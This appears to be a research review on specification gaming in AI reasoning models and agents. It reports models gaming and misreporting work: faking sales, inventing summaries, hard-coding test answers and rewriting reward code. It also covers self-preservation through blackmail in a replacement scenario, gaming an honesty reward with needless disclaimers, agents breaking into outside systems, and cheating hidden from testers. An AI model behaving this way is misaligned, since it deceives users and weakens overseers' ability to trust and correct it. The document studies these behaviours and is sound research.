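*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model records sales on the last day of a quarter. The valid sales won't reach its quota, but it can claim a colleague's sale as its own. In another, it sorts a user's emails and can hide one that recommends a better email assistant. In a third, it has to summarize an article whose file is empty. The information available to the model shows that a program will check only whether each task has an answer in the right format, so an invented summary will pass.

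The researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the developers had trained the second model from the first using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3 32B.

In every pair, the second model gamed its specification more often than the first, by 32% to 170%. These increases are relative, so a 170% rise would take a rate from 10% to 27%. OLMo, whose first version had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning, had the smallest increase. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. All the second models had trained on coding and mathematics problems.

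Some of this increase may reflect a greater ability to cheat rather than a greater willingness to. In the harder settings, such as the one with the empty file, the first models sometimes couldn't get far enough to cheat.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. Longer reasoning gives a model more time both to find a loophole and to recognize it as one. In the sales setting, Claude models cheated less when they reasoned more, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. The two Claude models had their highest or tied-for-highest overall gaming rates with no reasoning, which somewhat supports Aikido's guess that reasoning would have made the gym assistant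 refuse more often.

Among the leading models the researchers tested, Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed the least. Several of these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The comparisons of models before and after reasoning training are more useful because they show what that training changed.

### Why abler programmers can look more honest

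A study of programming seems to point the other way. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave AI agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to a whole operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The researchers measured reward hacking as

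gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had smaller gaps, but even the best had one.

An agent can score higher on visible tests than on hidden ones without deciding to cheat. On one task, agents often built a database that handled each type of query separately but failed when a query combined them. One passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much of the gap they measure therefore reflects whether an agent is competent enough to do the whole job. The settings with the invented summary and the false sale come closer to measuring what an agent chooses to do when honest work won't achieve the score.

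A simple model shows how both findings can be right. Let *p* be the chance that an agent can do a job properly. Let *q* be the chance that, when it can't, it hands in something that only looks right. If it never does this when it could do the job properly, the share of its work that is hollow is

(1 − *p*) × *q*

Suppose reasoning training doubles *q* but also makes the agent much more capable:

| Agent and job | *p* | *q* | Hollow work |
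|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent, ordinary job | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| Stronger agent, ordinary job | 80% | 60% | 12% |
| Weaker agent, impossible job | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Stronger agent, impossible job | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Compared with the weaker agent, the stronger one would give a customer with ordinary jobs half as much hollow work, but would give a researcher who set impossible jobs twice as much.

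The customer's advantage may not last if people give stronger agents harder work. In SpecBench, the gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the program. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew, in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, that a year earlier the best agent could complete only 2.5% of a set of freelance jobs. The best agents now do passable work about a fifth of the time. Despite this rapid progress, there are still many jobs on which an agent might fake the result.

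More searching didn't reliably close the gap either. On one task, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An early attempt was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later the agent produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed these attempts replaced the compiler with the table, which was useless to the user, because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

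### How much models and settings differ

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of current systems. It tested nine agents on tasks in ten categories, most with a planted opportunity to cheat. For example, an agent has to work out a photograph's location from what the picture shows, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue. Average cheating rates across the categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

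The security company Gray Swan later published results from 25 scenarios of its own, which UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Three models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | Phan and colleagues | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's testing, 0.8%. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 47% on CheatBench, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tests.

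Ability alone doesn't easily explain these differences, since these models are all recent and capable. The differences fit the neutral view better, because developers seem able to produce capable systems that game very often or fairly rarely. The comparison doesn't show which part of a developer's training process is responsible.

In a comparison of models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phan and colleagues also found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they had found an opportunity to cheat. This suggests that gaming has become more common across model generations, although the low rate for Opus 5.5 shows that this increase isn't inevitable.

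The same model can also behave very differently across settings. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of the professional office work but in only 2% of the board games. GPT-6 Astra always cheated when an interviewer asked it to do long calculations without code, but never cheated in software engineering. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when the researchers changed the instruction from beating the best chess algorithms to demonstrating "chess ability with other players". The original wording could easily make outside help seem acceptable.

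*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text games such as Wordle. For instance, some files contained the answer, and others let a player read its opponent's instructions. Software recorded whether a model used these opportunities, so nobody had to judge its behaviour. Across twelve models, the average rate of use ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but tried to alter what its opponent saw in only 5.7%.

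The models cheated more as the games became harder, as the (1 − *p*) in the formula would predict. They cheated less when the opportunity was harder to find, which suggests that in some games they didn't cheat because they hadn't found a way to. In a series of Wordle games, models often needed several games to discover the file with the answer. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. An option that a model has found stays in its option set at least as long as the model remembers it.

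Across the twelve models, the correlation between the average cheating rate and the share of games won without cheating is about 0.33. It falls to about 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, which won by far the fewest games. There is little sign here that skill at a game makes a model more or less honest, though twelve models are too few to be sure.

In one case, better planning led to the behaviour the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted simple grid games in which the score the agent sees can differ from a hidden score for doing what the designers intended. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single reward tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Qwen scored higher on both measures, 24 against 9 on the visible one and 48 against 13 on the hidden one. Because the loophole scored lower even on the visible measure,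 an agent that planned further ahead had no reason to use it.

The researchers then trained smaller models on the visible score. That score rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models had settled on the first strategy that earned a reward and stopped exploring before they found the safer one. More exploration might have helped, but the usual ways of encouraging it didn't solve the problem.

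### Whether models take a way out

Some models may cheat because they haven't been given an acceptable way to fail. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this in three settings where the task was impossible to complete normally, by telling the model that it could skip a task it couldn't solve or enter a command to stop.

Gaming fell sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed about the same or rose slightly for the others. The offer worked best with the missing article, where Grok gamed 7% of the time and every other model less than 3%. It worked less well in two coding settings, where passing one of the tests required a wrong answer.

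These models could already have acted honestly by reporting that the article was missing, or by submitting correct code and failing the faulty test. The offer gave them another option and also made clear that the user would accept an incomplete job. A model that had invented a summary because the task seemed to require one would no longer have a reason to, but a model pursuing only its score still would, since skipping the task earned nothing. The large drop therefore suggests that much of the gaming came from models that would accept a lower score once told that the user allowed it.

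Direct instructions had a similar effect. When the researchers told models not to use a particular exploit, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed anyway. In the sales setting, gaming almost disappeared. But an ordinary user often won't know which exploit to forbid, as the researchers did. Phan and colleagues tried more general reminders: "Don't cheat!" and a request for the model's own work. These often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher after the request for its own work.

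Skipping a task means giving up the score, so these results don't show whether a model would take a benign third option. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a better test. In a fictional company, the model learned that its users planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It strongly preferred ethical actions, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, when it had a wider range of options, but it often chose blackmail when the only alternative was accepting its replacement.

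This result is some of the best evidence that agents do harm because they see no better way to get what they want. The model behaved much better when it had a harmless way to pursue the same end. But it could always have accepted being replaced, so the blackmail also shows how little weight it gave the engineer when pursuing that end required harming him. We don't know what it would have done if it had sent the pleas and been ignored.

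In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) raise another problem with scenarios of this kind. If a harmful act is the only way to achieve the goal, a model may treat the act as the intended solution to a puzzle. Its choice is then weaker evidence that it wants to preserve itself.

### When the options found in training change the goal

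So far we have taken the model's objective as fixed while it searches. In reinforcement learning, what the model finds can also change its objective.

Suppose a model tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts and always passes, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. As a rough picture of training, let each kind of attempt become more common in proportion to how often it passes. The odds of using the exploit are then multiplied by 1/0.2 = 5 in each round:

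| Round of training | Odds of exploit to honest attempt | Share of attempts using the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% |

A model too weak to find the exploit would start at 0% and stay there. If the problems were harder and honest attempts passed only 2% of the time, the odds of using the exploit would rise fiftyfold each round. Real training is more complicated, but this shows how finding a loophole early can lead a model to rely on it. Developers can prevent this if they notice the exploit and fix the test before the exploit spreads.

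Some experiments suggest that what a model learns this way can be broader than a trick for passing certain tests. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. According to Uuk and colleagues, some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, though nobody had taught them to. This happened in fewer than 1% of attempts, but further training against gaming and other harmful behaviour didn't eliminate it.

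In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding problems, taken from Anthropic's real training, that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its trainers' aims and attempt sabotage, although the training had not rewarded any of these.

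When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but it mostly didn't develop the other misbehaviour. The exploit's effects therefore depended on whether using it broke a rule, so the model probably wasn't learning only a coding trick. It seems to have learned something more general about whether to respect what people want.

The researchers chose problems that the model could exploit and told it how, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But it complicates the neutral view. A model's search may serve whatever objective it has at any one moment, but the means it finds can change that objective over training. This is also a kind of revised end, but unlike the kind that Müller and Cannon or Petersen discuss, it doesn't require the model to have reflected on its goal or found a reason to change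 it.

Phan and colleagues describe another case in which Anthropic abandoned part of a training run. The agents had learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned, and to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

Gaming a task usually harms whoever set it, but it can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

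### How well the tests measure gaming

Gaming can also make it hard to tell how capable a system is. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

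| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

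In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse when the work required judgement, and METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics most, because a program can check the answers, but a flaw in that program can reward the wrong behaviour.

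Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead people to lose control of AI systems. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered all of it, and would apply outside the experiment. They rated the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Only two of the studies were about reward hacking, and none of the 19 received the top rating for applying to real use. Their search ended in August 2025, so the review doesn't cover the 2026 tests described here.

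Some of the newer tests also don't clearly measure a willingness to cheat. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well for not resisting shutdown, but only because it mistook the shutdown square for something to collect. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and their instructions for Wordle didn't forbid reading other files. Opus 5's behavior in CheatBench was less ambiguous. It wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next action, so it had understood what was expected of it.

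The tests also cover only part of the problem. Most measure whether a model cheats the person who set the task, and few measure how much harm it would do to a stranger to get a better result. The airline and gym cases suggest that a model could avoid cheating that person and still be willing to harm a stranger.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to real use. Researchers planted most of the opportunities, and a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less in the runs where they voiced such suspicions. That is mildly reassuring about the tests, although a model might have suspicions it doesn't voice.

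Low rates of detected cheating are especially hard to interpret. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of tasks and testers always notice, or that it cheats in 40% and they notice one case in 50. Planting opportunities to cheat reduces this problem because testers know where to look, but it doesn't help them find loopholes that only the model has found.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't distinguish hidden misbehaviour from real improvement, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
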